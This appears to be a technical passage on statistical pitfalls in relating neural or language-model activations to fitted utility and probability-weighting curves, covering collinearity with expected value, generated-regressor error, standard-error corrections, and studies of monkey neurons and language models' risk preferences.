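Orthogonalizing one regressor, which means replacing it with what is left after predicting it from the other, doesn't solve the problem, though many researchers hope it will. Mumford, Poline and Poldrack (2015) explain why in *Orthogonalization of Regressors in fMRI Models*. An ordinary regression already estimates each coefficient using only the variation that the regressors don't share. When the regressors are highly correlated, these estimates stay unbiased but become very variable. Orthogonalizing one regressor gives the shared variation to the other. In their simulation, two correlated events had true effects of 1 and 2. Orthogonalizing the second event's regressor left the estimates for that event unchanged but raised the estimate for the first event to about 3, the sum of the two effects.

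Replacing SU with its EV-orthogonal remainder therefore doesn't change SU's coefficient or p-value, only the meaning of EV's coefficient, which now includes everything the two share. If the researcher instead orthogonalizes EV with respect to SU, SU's coefficient includes the shared variation, and a unit that carries only EV appears to carry SU. Researchers can do this by accident: Mumford and colleagues report that versions of the imaging package SPM up to SPM8 automatically orthogonalized such regressors in the order the user entered them. Erdeniz and colleagues add that ignoring the correlation can lead researchers to attribute a function to the wrong part of the brain.

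Ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, makes the estimates more stable but tends to split the slope equally between SU and EV. Suppose a unit carries only SU, both regressors have a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.9986, and the penalty is 1% of the number of gambles. Ridge then assigns 56% of the true slope to SU and 44% to EV. For a unit that carries only EV, the percentages are reversed. The predictions are excellent in both cases, so cross-validation would not reveal the error. Ridge is therefore useful for predicting activations or training probes, but its coefficients are poor evidence about whether a unit carries SU or EV.

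A nested comparison tests whether adding SU to a regression with EV improves the fit. With one extra coefficient, the usual F-statistic is the square of the t-statistic on SU, so the two tests have the same power. Held-out prediction is also a fair test, but the improvement is tiny. In the example with α = 0.88, R² would rise from 0.1994 to 0.2000.

*Activity in Inferior Parietal and Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, a brain-imaging study of probabilities that people learned from experience, compared nested models using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes extra parameters and is lower for better models. Adding a linear effect of probability lowered the BIC from 78,707 to 78,491, but adding non-linear weighting raised it to 78,542. People's choices had also been linear in probability, so the fitted curve made the same predictions as the straight line, and no analysis of the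 brain signal could have separated the two.

### Choosing better gambles

In that study, the overlap comes from the agent, but it can also come from the gambles. In the expansion, the gambles determine how much px ln x and xp ln p ln(−ln p) vary independently of EV, and the agent determines their multipliers, α − 1 and γ − 1. Better gambles can increase this independent variation, but if both multipliers are zero, the fitted regressor equals EV whichever gambles are used.

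The usual advice is to choose gambles that reduce the correlation. *Using parametric regressors to disentangle properties of multi-feature processes*, for example, recommends selecting items carefully before an imaging study to avoid large correlations, and reporting those that remain. This is sensible, but correlation alone can be misleading. For a regression on two variables, Mumford and colleagues give the efficiency of one coefficient as

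(N − 1) · Var(SU) · (1 − r²),

where N is the number of observations. The last two factors multiply to the variance of the EV-orthogonal remainder, and this is what the design should increase. A design that reduces r by shrinking Var(SU) may achieve nothing.

For example, suppose the gambles combine EVs of $8, $10 and $12 with probabilities of 5%, 20% and 80%, so payoffs range from $10 to $240. For an agent with α = 0.88 and w(p) = p, the correlation between SU and EV drops to 0.73. But the remainder has a standard deviation of 0.86 units of utility, compared with 1.47 for gambles spread evenly over all probabilities and payoffs up to $240. If the unit's slope and noise stay the same, this design needs 2.9 times as many gambles as the even spread. Its one advantage is that a narrow range of EVs leaves less room for a curved response to EV.

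Fewer gambles are needed if they have the same EV but very different risks. If half of them are close to a sure $80 and half are close to a one-in-three chance of $240, the remainder's standard deviation doubles, and about 2,800 gambles are enough instead of 11,300. But SU and probability then rise and fall together, so a unit that responds only to probability would pass the test. A practical set of gambles includes such contrasts at several levels of EV and varies payoffs and probabilities enough to control for both. For probability weighting, it also needs some very small and very large probabilities.

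This method is limited when an agent is close to expected value (EV), because it then takes many more gambles to distinguish the fitted regressor from EV. In the original design, raising α from 0.88 to 0.94 halves the agent's distance from EV and increases the number of gambles needed from 11,300 to 48,000.

### How close language models are to expected value

Several 2026 studies suggest that recent language models often choose much as an EV maximizer would. The reasoning models in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* did so, and the paper's fits show how uninformative the fitted curves can be in that case. The study used only three pairs of gambles, each framed once as gains and once as losses. With explicit probabilities, the fitted utility exponent was 0.87 for GPT-5.1 and 1.33 for Olmo-3-7B-Think, and the weighting parameters were 0.81 and 1.16. The 95% interval reported for GPT-5.1's exponent was 1.28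 to 1.35, which excludes the estimate itself.

This happens because, under the paper's formulas, both sets of parameters rank the three pairs exactly as EV does, so an agent that always takes the better option makes the same choices under either set. Yet one set describes a risk-averse utility and the other a risk-seeking one, and their EV-orthogonal remainders have largely opposite signs. The direction of a regressor built from either remainder would therefore depend on where the parameter search happened to stop. The paper warns that its fits can have identifiability problems.

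Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, measured the trend across generations. They offered language models either a 50% chance of 20 tokens (an imaginary currency) or a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. The certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. A risk-neutral model's would be about 9.5, rather than the gamble's EV of 10, because the sure amounts rose in whole tokens. Most of the newest models also switched abruptly from the gamble to the sure amount. The researchers suggest that newer models are more consistent because they calculate EV. They support this with the finding that older models came closer to EV when they could write out their reasoning or see all the sure amounts together.

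Newer models don't always follow EV. In another test, gambles paid either half or one and a half times their EV, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10 but gave up about 8% of the EV to avoid risk at $10 million. With w(0.5) = 0.5, these choices imply an α of about 1 at the low stakes and about 0.4 at the high ones. Higher stakes can separate SU from EV in an agent that looks risk-neutral in small gambles. But power utility with a fixed α predicts that the agent gives up the same percentage of EV at all stakes, so the researcher would need a different utility function to fit these choices.

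Two of the open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality at all stakes. This is inconvenient because outside researchers can record activations only from models whose weights they have. All these gambles also used a 50% probability, so they didn't test probability weighting.

Claude Opus 5 was the exception among the newest models, as it was strongly risk-averse in six of thirteen realistic scenarios. But its certainty equivalent changed by almost 1.5 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts were presented together or separately, while the certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash didn't change.

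Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, faced a similar conflict. Language models that answered without reasoning often violated basic axioms of rational choice, such as transitivity, so the researchers fitted utility curves only to reasoning models. The main one, Qwen3-4B, had a utility exponent of about 1 and an almost straight weighting curve. In these studies, models consistent enough to fit usually followed EV, and models that departed from EV were often too inconsistent for one pair of curves to describe.

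### Changing the agent's attitude

If an agent follows EV, the researcher can try to change its attitude to risk while keeping the gambles the same. EV then stays constant for each gamble while SU changes. Suppose the researcher records activations for gamble i in a neutral condition and again after inducing fear. If the unit carries SU with a slope of b in both conditions, the change in its activation is

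activation_i(fear) − activation_i(neutral) = c + b·[SU_i(fear) − SU_i(neutral)] + noise,

where c is any change that is the same for all gambles. Responses to EV, payoff, probability or an unusual number cancel out if the manipulation leaves them unchanged, even if they are curved.

For example, an agent might have w(p) = p throughout, with α = 1 in the neutral condition and 0.5 after the manipulation. SU then equals EV in the neutral condition, so that condition alone can't separate them. But the predicted change between conditions has a correlation of only 0.10 with EV. If SU explains 20% of the activation's variance in the neutral condition, and the noise is independent in the two conditions, about 740 gambles give 80% power. That number accounts for keeping EV as a control, in case the manipulation changes how strongly the unit responds to it.

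Tak and colleagues show that such changes are possible. They induced emotions in Qwen3-4B by prompting it to act out a feeling and, separately, by steering its activations with an emotion vector. With both methods, fear lowered the utility exponent below 1 and bent the weighting curve. Prompting often had extreme effects, and Qwen3-4B almost never gambled when told to act afraid. Steering had more gradual effects, and a stronger vector lowered the exponent further. Part of the change may be counted twice, though, because the certainty equivalents of single-payoff gambles like theirs can't separate α from δ.

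An emotional prompt introduces a confound because its words can affect how the network processes everything after them, including payoffs and probabilities. If fear makes a unit respond less to large payoffs for a reason unrelated to choice, the result would look like lower utility for large payoffs. And if the agent never gambles under a prompt, α can't be estimated from its choices.

Steering avoids the extra words but alters the activations that the researcher wants to study. For Qwen3-4B, Tak and colleagues added the vectors at layers 25 and 26. While the network processes the gamble, earlier layers produce the same activations with or without steering, so they can't show any change in SU. Later layers contain the vector and its effects. Subtracting the average change removes the vector but not its interactions with the gamble.

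Changing who receives the payoff is a gentler manipulation. With the same token gambles, Mikaelson and colleagues found that Kimi K3's certainty equivalent was 9.60 when it chose for itself and 7.76 when it chose for a person. For GLM-5.2 the values were 9.50 and 8.34. GPT-5.6 Sol and three other models hardly changed. Telling the models that tokens would bring GPU cores, stronger steering towards helpfulness or money also had an effect. Of the 42 comparisons that met the researchers' criteria, 20 showed a reliable change, 18 of them towards caution. *Expert Financial Advice Neurobiologically “Offloads” Financial Decision-Making under Risk*, the fMRI study described earlier, provides a human parallel. It compared, with and without the expert's advice, how people's brain responses varied with probability.

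A good control is a second manipulation that moves choices in the opposite direction. In Qwen3-4B, for example, a prompt to act out anger increased gambling even when the gamble had a lower EV than the sure amount. If a unit carries SU, the slope b should be the same for fear and anger, even though the predicted changes have opposite signs. A general effect of emotional language is unlikely to produce that pattern. Testing several strengths of the same manipulation is a further check, because the activations should follow the α fitted at each strength.

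The model's choices might also change while the values it assigns stay the same. To illustrate emotional prompts, Tak and colleagues give an example in which the model calculates that the gamble has the higher EV, then avoids it because the user wants it to show fear. If Qwen3-4B chooses this way, its activations while it reads the gamble may represent only EV. The fitted curves would still describe its choices under the fear prompt well, but they would summarize a rule it applies after valuing the gamble.

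## How estimation error passes into the activation regression

The second stage treats the fitted regressor as exact, although the parameters used to compute it are estimates. Even a poor estimate of α does little harm if SU is the only regressor, but if the regression also includes EV, a modest error can greatly change the size of SU's coefficient or reverse its sign.

### Why errors did little harm in studies of learning

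Wilson and Niv worked out what happens when a brain signal follows one regressor and the researcher uses another. If both have a standard deviation of 1, then on average

estimated coefficient = true coefficient × ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between the true and the fitted regressor. The t-statistic is about

t = ρ · CNR · √(T − 2) / √(1 + CNR²(1 − ρ²)).

Here T is the number of observations, and CNR, the contrast-to-noise ratio, is the true coefficient divided by the standard deviation of the noise.

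They applied this to the learning rate. When the distribution of rewards stays fixed, the prediction errors computed with any two learning rates correlate at 0.71 or higher. With 50 trials and a contrast-to-noise ratio of 1, the t-statistic is 6.9 with the right learning rate and 4.0 with the worst possible, which is still significant at p < 0.001.

Two existing datasets were consistent with the theory. In one, 16 people chose between stimuli with fixed payoffs and a stimulus that paid either nothing or 40 cents. Wilson and Niv repeated the regression with 100 learning rates between 0.01 and 1, and the coefficients in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the ventral striatum, hardly changed. For most people, the log-likelihood of the brain data differed by less than 2 between the best and worst learning rates.

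In the other dataset, 16 people each made 300 choices between four options whose average payoffs drifted. For the signal in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the coefficient for the value of the chosen option again changed little with the learning rate, while the coefficient for the prediction error changed more. The prediction error correlated significantly with the signal at low learning rates, and the value of the chosen option did so at higher ones. A researcher could therefore have attributed a different function to this region just by using a different learning rate.

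According to Wilson and Niv, this robustness helps researchers locate a learning signal in the brain but leaves them barely able to distinguish similar signals with the regression. In the fixed-reward task, for example, a region whose activity followed only the reward would look much like one whose activity followed the prediction error. Wilson and Niv recommend simulating how sensitive the results are to each parameter before running an experiment.

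The same formulas give a similarly small effect for gambles. If the true α is 0.7 and the fit returns 0.8, the SU values computed with the two αs have a correlation of 0.9985 for the uniform gambles of the previous section, with w(p) = p. If SU explains 20% of an activation's variance, the CNR is 0.5, and with 1,000 gambles the error lowers t from 15.80 to 15.77.

### What changes when the regression includes EV

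Once EV is in the regression, SU's coefficient depends only on the EV-orthogonal remainders. Call the true remainder R, the fitted one R̂, and the activation's true slope on SU b. The estimated slope is then, on average,

b̂ = b · corr(R, R̂) · SD(R) / SD(R̂).

For a true α of 0.7 and a fitted α of 0.8, the true and fitted remainders have a correlation of 0.999, even higher than before. But their standard deviations are 0.0332 and 0.0207, so b̂ is 1.6 times b. The remainder is roughly proportional to α − 1, which is −0.3 for the true α and −0.2 for the fitted α, so the fitted remainder is smaller and its coefficient is larger.

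For a unit that carries only SU, with a true α of 0.7, other estimates give:

| Fitted α | Correlation of remainders | Coefficient on SU | Coefficient on EV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.999 | 0.70b | 0.31b |
| 0.7 | 1 | b | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.999 | 1.60b | −0.61b |
| 0.9 | 0.996 | 3.40b | −2.42b |
| 1.1 | −0.986 | −3.79b | 4.77b |

As long as the estimated α stays below 1, a test of whether SU's coefficient differs from zero works almost as well as with the true α. Error in α has a larger effect on the coefficient's size. The previous section placed a unit between EV and SU using the ratio of its slope on SU − EV to its slope on EV. That ratio should be 1 for this unit, but it is 0.69 when the fitted α is 0.6 and 1.61 when it is 0.8. If the estimated α rises above 1, the coefficient changes sign, as in the earlier example of regressor recovery.

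If an agent is close to maximizing expected value, estimation error can push its estimated α across 1. For example, if the true α is 0.88 and the estimate is normally distributed around it with a standard error of 0.1, the estimate exceeds 1 about 12% of the time.

When two parameters are wrong, the remainder can change in shape as well as size. Suppose the agent has α = 0.6, δ = 0.9 and γ = 0.65, and the fit returns α = 0.8 and δ = 1.2. The true and fitted parameters rank single-payoff gambles identically. Over the uniform gambles, the two lists of SU correlate at 0.994, but the remainders correlate at only 0.77. The coefficient happens to be almost right, at 0.98b, but t falls by nearly a quarter, so the test needs about 1.7 times as many gambles. If the true and fitted parameters are swapped, the coefficient is 0.60b.

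### The same error in every gamble

Researchers often expect measurement error to shrink a coefficient. In the textbook case, each observation of the regressor has its own independent error, and

b̂ = b · Var(R) / (Var(R) + Var(error)).

This ratio is always below 1. For the fitted α of 0.8, it would predict 0.87b, whereas the actual result is 1.60b.

The formula fails because the gambles don't have independent errors. With w(p) = p, a small error in α changes the SU of gamble i by about

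(α̂ − α) · p_i x_i^α ln x_i.

The first factor is the same for every gamble. If α̂ is too high, that same error distorts the fitted utility of every payoff, so adding gambles to the activation data doesn't average it out. Only more or better choice data can reduce it.

This also rules out the common remedy of using an instrument, a second variable that correlates with the true regressor but not with the error in the first measurement. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) proposes a correction based on multiple measures and describes an earlier version in which researchers repeat an experiment and use the later outcomes as instruments for the first ones. The earlier version works if the errors in the two runs are independent.

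A researcher might therefore fit α to each half of the choices and use the second SU as an instrument for the first. The errors in the two estimates are indeed independent, but the method still fails. Near EV, each fitted remainder is about (α̂ − 1)h, where h is the part of px ln x that is orthogonal to EV. If the two halves give α̂₁ and α̂₂, the instrumental estimate is

b̂ = b(α − 1)(α̂₂ − 1)Var(h) / [(α̂₁ − 1)(α̂₂ − 1)Var(h)] = b(α − 1) / (α̂₁ − 1).

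The second fit cancels out, and the error in the first remains.

### An uneven contest with EV

The gamble's description gives every payoff and probability, so EV can be calculated exactly. SU comes from a fit, so a comparison of the two is between an exact regressor and an inexact one.

The bias runs in only one direction, so estimation error by itself doesn't make an EV unit look like an SU unit, although a curved response to EV can. If a unit carries only EV, SU's true coefficient is zero even if the estimate of α is wrong. Wooldridge's textbook *Econometric Analysis of Cross Section and Panel Data* gives the general result that, in large samples, the usual t-test of whether an estimated regressor has a coefficient of zero stays valid if the noise is unrelated to the variables used to construct that regressor.

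If a unit carries only SU, by contrast, part of SU's effect can appear in EV's coefficient. With a true α of 0.7 and a fitted α of 0.6, that coefficient is 0.31b instead of zero, and the researcher may conclude that the unit represents a mixture of SU and EV. If SU explains 20% of the activation's variance, a regression with 8,400 gambles has an 80% chance of detecting this false effect of EV at the 5% level, and the chance rises with more gambles.

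Some analyses run one regression on SU and another on EV, and pick the one that fits better. If a unit encodes SU for an agent with α = 0.88 and w(p) = p, EV predicts the true SU with an R² of 0.9972. SU computed from a mistaken estimate of α = 0.75 predicts it with an R² of 0.9957, so the analysis picks EV even though the unit encodes SU. When the estimate of α has a standard error of 0.1, the analysis makes this error about 26% of the time, even if the activations contain no noise. With a standard error of 0.05, it does so about 2.5% of the time.

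To measure this handicap, the researcher can choose a plausible α, generate artificial activations that encode the resulting SU, simulate choices, refit the model to them, and count how often EV fits the activations better than the refitted SU. If this happens often in the simulations, a better fit for EV in the real data is only weak evidence that the activations encode EV.

### Comparing models or checkpoints

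Wilson and Niv considered one subject and one regressor at a time. Katahira and Toyama extended their mathematics to comparisons between groups, and found that small errors could lead to seriously wrong conclusions. They simulated 20 patients with a learning rate of 0.2 and 20 healthy people with a learning rate of 0.4, and gave both groups the same brain response to a given prediction error. They then computed everyone's prediction errors with a shared learning rate of 0.3, as some studies of depression had done.

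The patients' responses appeared significantly weaker, by 0.68 standard deviations (Cohen's d; p = 0.039). Katahira and Toyama then split the prediction error into the reward and the expected reward, which researchers do as a stricter test. The spurious difference in the response to the expected reward was much larger (d = 1.96).

When the true coefficient is 1 in both groups, their formulas give an average estimate of 0.97 for the patients and 1.03 for the healthy people if the prediction error is the only regressor. In the stricter regression, which separates the reward from the expected reward, the coefficients on the expected reward are 0.77 and 1.17. These are further from 1 because the experimenter knows the reward exactly, so all the estimation error is in the expected reward. Adding EV to a regression on SU likewise concentrates the estimation error in the part of SU that EV does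 not explain.

An even closer parallel is a variant of the regression that uses the reward and the whole prediction error as its two regressors. The reward's coefficient should be zero, but it is 0.23 in the patients and −0.17 in the healthy people, so the reward, which is known, absorbs part of the effect of the prediction error, which is estimated. Adding trials made the spurious group differences larger, because it reduced the noise but not the bias.

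Suppose a researcher compares two checkpoints of a language model, which are copies saved at different stages of training. Fine-tuning has raised α from 0.6 to 0.8, and a certain unit carries each checkpoint's own SU with the same slope b. If the researcher uses α = 0.7 for both, the uniform gambles give:

| Regression | Slope before fine-tuning | Slope after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| SU alone | 1.01b | 0.99b |
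| SU and EV | 1.43b | 0.62b |

In the second row, fine-tuning changed only the agent's attitude to risk, but the unit's response to value appears to have more than halved. The lack of a significant difference between the checkpoints' fitted parameters doesn't justify using the same parameter values for both, since Katahira and Toyama note that the spurious difference in responses can be significant even when the difference in learning rates is not.

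Fitting each checkpoint separately removes this bias, but each slope then has its own error, which is largest for the checkpoint closer to EV. A hierarchical fit reduces the noise, but it brings back some of the bias if it pulls both checkpoints towards a common mean. Katahira and Toyama recommend reporting results from several fitting methods. A difference that appears only with shared parameters is suspect, although the noise in separate fits could also hide a real difference.

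The scale of the regressor can also create apparent differences between checkpoints. In a learning model, doubling a person's sensitivity to reward has the same effect on the predicted brain signal as doubling the coefficient, so Katahira and Toyama advise against including a sensitivity parameter in the regressor. For gambles, the researcher should likewise use SU rather than φ·SU. Otherwise, if two checkpoints have the same slope on SU, the one with twice the φ will seem to have half the slope.

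### When the choice model lacks a component

Fitting each group carefully doesn't help if the choice model is wrong. In another simulation by Katahira and Toyama, people gradually forgot the values of options they hadn't chosen, and 30 patients forgot faster than 30 healthy people. The response to prediction errors was again the same in both groups. When the fitted model had no forgetting, the patients' response seemed weaker (d = 1.04), and in the stricter regression their response to the expected reward also seemed weaker (d = 1.85). The differences were no longer significant when the fitted model included forgetting.

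For gambles, the missing component might be probability weighting. Suppose two checkpoints both have α = 0.88, but only the second distorts probabilities, with γ = 0.65. In each checkpoint, a unit's activation is linear in that checkpoint's own SU, with slope b. If the researcher computes SU with α = 0.88 and w(p) = p for both, and includes EV as a regressor, the estimated slope on SU is b for the first checkpoint and about −0.1b for the second. The second checkpoint would seem to have lost its value signal. In a real analysis, leaving out the weighting would also change the fitted α, so the size of the error would depend on which gambles the agent chose between.

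These simulations don't show how many published differences are spurious. Katahira and Toyama mention one study of people with unmedicated depression in which the weaker response to reward prediction errors stayed the same size when the researchers fitted each person's learning rate. But that study's model didn't include forgetting, so a missing component could still explain the result.

### Correcting the standard errors

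Economists call a quantity like SU a generated regressor, a term they took from Pagan (1984), *Econometric Issues in the Analysis of Regressions with Generated Regressors*. If the first stage estimates its parameters consistently, the second-stage coefficients are also consistent, meaning they approach the true values as both datasets grow. But Murphy and Topel (1985), in *Estimation and Inference in Two-Step Econometric Models*, point out that the usual hypothesis tests ignore the first stage's sampling error and are therefore biased even in large samples. The t-test against zero does not have this bias.

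Hardin (2002), in *The robust variance estimator for two-stage models*, writes Murphy and Topel's corrected variance as

V₂ + V₂(C V₁ Cᵀ − R V₁ Cᵀ − C V₁ Rᵀ)V₂.

V₁ is the covariance matrix of the first-stage estimates, and V₂ is the uncorrected covariance matrix of the second-stage coefficients. C measures how strongly the second stage depends on the first-stage parameters, and R (which here does not mean the remainder) measures how much noise the two stages share. If the choices and activations come from separate data, R is zero and the correction can only increase the variance.

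Hardin's example uses 100 credit-card applicants. The first stage predicts each applicant's probability of acceptance, and the second uses this probability, along with other variables, to explain the number of negative reports in the applicant's credit history. The corrected standard errors are roughly double the uncorrected ones. The correction changes the z-statistic for monthly spending from −3.4 to −1.6, even though spending is observed rather than estimated. In an activation regression, EV's standard error likewise needs correcting, even though EV is not estimated.

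If α is the only uncertain parameter and the two stages use separate data, the correction becomes

SE(b̂)² ≈ uncorrected SE² + (s · SE(α̂))²,

where s is the rate at which b̂ changes with α̂. For the uniform gambles, s is about 4b at α = 0.7 and 9b at α = 0.88. If α̂ has a standard error of 0.05, the second term alone contributes a standard error of 20% of b in the first case and 45% in the second. Recording more activations reduces only the first term. So for the agent with α = 0.88, the 95% interval would extend about 0.9b in each direction even with unlimited activation data.

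### Bootstrapping both stages

The formula assumes that b̂ changes roughly in a straight line with α̂, which is a poor assumption near α = 1. Bellemare, in *‘Metrics Monday*, describes bootstrapping the whole procedure as a commonly accepted and relatively easy alternative. For gambles, with different ones in the choice and activation data, this means:

1. Draw pairs of gambles from the choice data at random with replacement. Keep both orders of a pair, and all its repeats, together.
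2. Refit all the parameters to these choices, with the same limits and starting points as the original fit.
3. Compute SU for every gamble in the activation data.
4. Draw gambles from the activation data with replacement, and regress their activations on the new SU and EV.
5. Repeat these steps 1,000 times, and report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the coefficient.

Bootstrapping only step 4 would hold the fitted parameters fixed and miss the first stage's estimation error. If some gambles appear in both datasets, each bootstrap replicate should use the same draw of gambles for both stages.

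Percentiles are better than a standard deviation here, because a few samples with α̂ close to 1 can give very large coefficients of either sign. If many samples fall on each side of 1, the interval for b will be too wide to be useful. It should be that wide, because the choices then don't show whether the agent's utility curves upwards or downwards.

With the deterministic choices described earlier, the bootstrap understates first-stage error, estimating it at almost zero. A posterior distribution is safer in that case, though its width may depend on the prior.

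### Using posterior draws

A Bayesian fit to the choices returns many draws of the parameters, each reasonably compatible with the choices. For each draw, the researcher computes SU, regresses the activations on SU and EV, and draws a coefficient from a normal distribution whose mean is that regression's estimate and whose standard deviation is its standard error. The middle 95% of these coefficients gives an interval that includes the uncertainty from both stages. The activations don't influence the parameters, so SU still represents only what the choices imply.

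To get a single estimate, the researcher can average each gamble's SU over the draws and run one regression on those averages. Averaging the coefficients instead would be a mistake, because draws near α = 1 can dominate the average.

For an agent close to EV, the researcher can also postpone the problem by replacing SU with the separate correction terms of the previous section. These terms contain no fitted parameters, so the ordinary standard errors of their coefficients are valid. The uncertainty in α and γ then matters only when the researcher compares those coefficients with the agent's choices.

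### Fitting choices and activations together

The remaining option is a joint fit, which finds the parameters that maximise

ln L(choices | α, γ, δ, φ) + ln L(activations | α, γ, δ, b).

Hardin calls this the full-information approach. It uses all the data and carries the uncertainty through automatically, as long as both parts of the model are right.

But a joint fit assumes that the unit carries SU, which the analysis is supposed to test. With 500 choices and 50,000 activations, the activations may largely determine α. If the unit carries a compressed version of EV, the fit can lower α to match it while predicting the choices only slightly worse. The fitted SU would then match the activations partly because it was fitted to them. The researcher can check for this by comparing the joint estimates with those from choices alone. If the joint estimate of α is well outside the interval from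 the choices, the two parts of the model fit best at different values of α.

### Errors that remain after correction

All these methods estimate how much the results would vary if the choice model were correct. As described earlier, fixing δ at 1 can give a stable but wrong estimate of α. Every bootstrap sample and posterior draw then gives nearly the same estimate, and the interval for the activation coefficient is narrow even though the regressor is wrong.

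Correcting for estimation error also can't fix a mismatch between the prompts used to elicit choices and those used to record activations. More choice data would only give more precise estimates of curves that don't apply to the recordings.

Missing components are easier to detect, at least if they affect the choices. Katahira and Toyama suggest training a recurrent neural network, which can learn almost any dependence on past choices and rewards, and comparing its predictions with those of the fitted model. For described gambles, a flexible network could predict choices from the payoffs, probabilities and order of the options. If it predicts new choices clearly better than the fitted curves do, the curves omit something that affects the choices. The network can't replace the curves, however, because it doesn't necessarily compute a value for each gamble that could serve as a regressor.

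## Fitting the curves to neural activity directly and comparing them with behaviour

The researcher can also reverse the two stages, first fitting α, γ and δ to the activity of a neuron or unit without using any choices. The researcher then compares these values with the parameters fitted to the agent's choices, so errors in the behavioural estimates affect only this comparison.

Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014) made an early comparison of this kind, for utility alone, in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*. They measured two monkeys' utility functions from their choices. The functions curved upwards for small rewards and flattened for larger ones, and the responses of dopamine neurons to reward reflected the same non-linear shape.

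### One hundred lotteries and 686 neurons

In *A neuronal prospect theory model in the brain reward circuitry* (2022), Imaizumi, Tymula and colleagues added probability weighting. They showed two monkeys lotteries as pie charts, with green segments for the amount of liquid (0.1 to 1.0 mL) and blue segments for the probability of getting it (10% to 100%). Ten amounts and ten probabilities gave 100 lotteries. Monkey SUN made 44,883 choices between pairs of them, and monkey FU made 19,292. The neural recordings came from separate trials in which the monkeys saw one lottery and made no choice.

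The researchers fitted four models to the choices: expected value (EV), power utility with w(p) = p, power utility with one-parameter Prelec weighting, and power utility with two-parameter weighting. They compared the models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is 2k − 2 ln L for a model with k free parameters. Lower is better, so an extra parameter improves the AIC only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1. The two-parameter model had the lowest AIC for both monkeys, with estimates of α = 0.80, δ = 0.57 and γ = 1.43 for SUN, and α = 0.52, δ = 0.57 and γ = 1.12 for FU. Both weighting curves were concave and lay above the line w(p) = p at every uncertain probability in the experiment, whereas the curve in people is usually an inverse S.

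Every lottery had a single payoff, so the certainty equivalent depends on γ and the ratio δ/α, not on α alone. An α below 1 is therefore not enough to show that both monkeys are risk-averse, as Imaizumi and colleagues conclude. With their estimates, a 50% chance of 1 mL is worth a sure 0.66 mL to SUN, which is risk-seeking, and 0.48 mL to FU, which is close to the EV. Gambles with two non-zero payoffs would have helped to estimate α, and monkeys can handle them. In *Risky choice*, Ferrari-Toniolo, Seak and Schultz (2022) gave three monkeys gambles with up to three outcomes, and a model with probability weighting explained their choices better than EV or expected utility did.

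For each neuron, Imaizumi and colleagues then fitted

R = g·w(p)·u(x) + b,

where R is the firing rate, x the amount of liquid, b a baseline and g the gain, which is negative if the neuron fires less for better lotteries. With α, γ and δ, this makes five free parameters per neuron, estimated from 100 to 120 trials.

They fitted the curves only to neurons that passed a screen. They first regressed each neuron's firing on probability and amount, and kept the neuron only if both coefficients were significant and had the same sign in at least one of four overlapping one-second windows. This left 164 of the 686 neurons, and the results describe only those. Only about three would have passed by chance, so the screen detected a real effect, but it also removed neurons that responded to only one of the two quantities or to the two in opposite directions.

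Some neurons passed in several windows, so the 164 neurons gave 299 signals. The two-parameter model had the best average AIC in the dorsal striatum (63 signals), the ventral striatum (93) and the central orbitofrontal cortex (116). In the medial orbitofrontal cortex (27), no model was clearly best. The researchers suggest that this region may simply signal EV, but an inconclusive comparison of so few signals can't support that, and 15 of the 17 neurons that produced them came from SUN. The tests also treat signals from the same neuron as independent, which overstates the evidence in every region.

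A more serious gap is that all four models multiply a function of probability by a function of amount. None of them describes a neuron that adds probability and amount, though such a neuron would pass the screen. Over the 100 lotteries, EV accounts for 88% of the variance in p + x, while the two-parameter model accounts for 94% with α = δ = 0.5 and γ = 1, which makes SU the square root of EV. Curved utility and weighting can therefore fit better than EV even in neurons that don't compute a product. The screening regression was an additive model, so it would have been easy to include in the comparison.

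### The neurons' own parameters

Imaizumi and colleagues grouped the 272 signals from the first three regions into five clusters, each containing signals with similar parameters. They built a small network that added the average responses of three clusters and subtracted those of the other two, whose firing mostly fell as value rose. They simulated 40,000 choices with this network and fitted the usual choice model to them. The table compares the results for the monkeys, the three largest clusters and the network. The last two columns are certainty equivalents calculated from the parameters.

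| Source | α | δ | γ | 10% chance of 1 mL | 50% chance of 1 mL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices, monkey SUN | 0.80 | 0.57 | 1.43 | 0.096 mL | 0.66 mL |
| Choices, monkey FU | 0.52 | 0.57 | 1.12 | 0.061 mL | 0.48 mL |
| Cluster 1 (130 signals) | 0.64 | 1.30 | 2.64 | under 0.001 mL | 0.46 mL |
| Cluster 2 (78 signals) | 0.29 | 0.38 | 1.82 | 0.003 mL | 0.51 mL |
| Cluster 3 (25 signals) | 3.2 | 3.5 | 2.7 | under 0.001 mL | 0.67 mL |
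| Simulated network | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.67 | 0.016 mL | 0.58 mL |

The paper concludes that the network reconstructs the monkeys' preferences, but this is true only loosely. The network's utility and weighting curves are concave like the monkeys', and its value for the 50% lottery falls between theirs. However, its value for a 10% chance is about a quarter of FU's and a sixth of SUN's.

The network's α is also close to FU's, although 110 of the 164 neurons came from SUN. Imaizumi and colleagues acknowledge that the uneven numbers must affect the clusters. Their standard deviation for the network's α is only 0.017, but it comes from repeating the simulated choices with the same clusters, so it doesn't include uncertainty about the neurons.

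That uncertainty is large. For a neuron that follows EV, with EV explaining 46% of the variance in its firing over 115 trials, the standard error is about 0.32 for α and 0.33 for γ when all five parameters are free. If EV explains only 24%, the standard error of α is about 0.52. In the paper's four example neurons, probability and amount explain between 24% and 51% of the variance.

Some of the variety among neurons is therefore estimation error. The clustering algorithm, k-means, divides any set of points into as many groups as the researcher requests, so it would produce clusters with different average curves even if all the neurons shared one curve. The gap in α between the first two clusters is about the size of one neuron's standard error. The third cluster, with an α of 3.2, is harder to explain as estimation error, although very noisy fits can produce extreme values. Fitting each neuron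 twice, on separate halves of its trials, would show how much of the variety is stable.

### When a match comes from pooling

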